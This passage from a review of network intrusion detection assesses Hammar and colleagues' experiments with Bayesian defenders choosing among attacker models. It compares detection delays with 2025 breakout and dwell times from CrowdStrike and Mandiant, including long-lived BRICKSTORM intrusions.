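Hammar and colleagues ran four experiments in simulation and one on an emulated network of 64 servers. The defender's probabilities settled on the right answer after 5 steps when it had to decide whether the attacker planned one or two steps ahead, and after 18 steps when it had to decide whether there were 9 or 12 clients. They took longer to settle when the defender had more conjectures to consider, and the defender performed worse the further its conjecture was from the truth. When the number of clients changed at every step, the conjectures never settled.

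In the fifth experiment, the defender blocked addresses that triggered alerts, and the probabilities of those alerts changed at step 50.

| Source of traffic | No alert | Medium-priority alert | High-priority alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client, before the change | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Attacker, before the change | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Client, after the change | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attacker, after the change | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

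A medium-priority alert triples the odds that the traffic comes from an attacker before the change, but cuts them to a third afterwards. A defender still using the old model would therefore treat these alerts as evidence of an attacker when they are now evidence against one.

The learned policy blocked about as little client traffic as a Snort rule that reacts only to high-priority alerts, and about as much attacker traffic as one that reacts to medium-priority alerts. Hammar and colleagues report that the policy adapted to the change. But the defender's only two conjectures were exactly the two sets of probabilities in the table. The test on the emulated network therefore shows that the method can choose between correct models, but it doesn't show that the method copes when all its models are wrong. The attacker also attacked at every step, whatever the defender did.

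Bayes' rule can make such a switch slow. Suppose both conjectures start equally likely and all the traffic comes from clients. After 49 steps, the first conjecture is typically more than two billion times as likely as the second. After the change, the new evidence takes about 38 steps to cancel this lead. With 30-second steps, canceling the lead built up over a whole day of the old conditions would take almost 19 hours. Wald's test has the same weakness when an intrusion follows a long quiet period. A simple remedy would be to keep the probability of every conjecture at 0.001 or more, which would shorten the switch to about 12 steps.

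Computing time is another limit. The method took about 7 minutes to converge with two conjectures and more than three hours with 768 combinations of conjectures. Fictitious play took about 80 hours, though Hammar and colleagues warn that the two methods are designed to find different equilibria.

### Minutes and months

Three hours is too long against many criminals. CrowdStrike (2026) measures *breakout time*, the time from an intruder's first access to their move onto another system. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) uses the company's 2025 investigations to measure *dwell time*, which is how long an intruder stays undetected. It also measures how soon the group that breaks in hands its access to a second group, which may then deploy ransomware.

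| Event in 2025 | Time | Steps of 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off to a second group, median | 22 seconds | Less than 1 |
| Fastest breakout | 27 seconds | Less than 1 |
| Start of data theft in one intrusion | Within 4 minutes | At most 8 |
| Breakout by criminals, average | 29 minutes | 58 |
| Dwell time, median | 14 days | 40,320 |
| Dwell time in espionage cases, median | 122 days | 351,360 |

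The models fit the middle of this range best. With Hammar's alert distributions and one false alarm a week, CUSUM takes about four minutes to raise an alarm, soon enough to stop an average criminal before the breakout. Even an alarm after a single step comes too late to stop the fastest criminals. The models also assign the same loss to every step of delay, although a step that lets an intruder reach a second system may do far more damage than the one before.

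In 2022, the median hand-off took more than eight hours. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) now advises defenders to treat routine malware alerts as signs of an impending second intrusion. Delay does more harm than it used to, so the threshold in the models should fall. The base-rate argument still applies, however, and most of the extra responses may be to harmless activity. The advice therefore suits reversible responses that cause little disruption, such as isolating one laptop, better than it suits closing the gateway.

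Dwell time differs from a detector's delay because it can end when someone other than the defender reveals the intrusion. Organisations discovered 52 per cent of the intrusions themselves, outsiders reported 34 per cent, and the attackers announced 14 per cent. In ransomware cases, the attackers' share was 44 per cent, so a short dwell time may only mean that the attack succeeded quickly. The figures also omit undiscovered intrusions. Median dwell time rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, which Mandiant attributes largely to long-term espionage and to North Korean IT workers hired under false identities.

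The average time to detect an intrusion can be much longer than the median. In the older incidents that Farhang and Grossklags examined, a few intrusions lasted for years and raised the average to 198 days, but defenders found about 72 per cent of the intrusions sooner than that.

The longest stays also undermine the assumptions that an intruder affects the alerts and that a defender's move always removes the intruder, as it does in FlipIt and the models of rebuilding. Intrusions with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that spies install on routers and similar devices, lasted 393 days on average. These devices usually cannot run detection software. If an intruder there causes no alerts elsewhere, the likelihood ratio is 1 at every step, and no threshold on the evidence can help. Scheduled rebuilding may not limit such a stay either, since BRICKSTORM routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups,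 according to Kutscher.

Long stays also make it harder to correct a wrong model. The belief can replace the history of alerts only if the model is right. A defender who later learns that an alert should have had a ratio of 2 instead of 5 has to recalculate the belief from the original records. Many organisations keep logs for 90 days, so in an average BRICKSTORM case, the records of the first 300 days would be gone.
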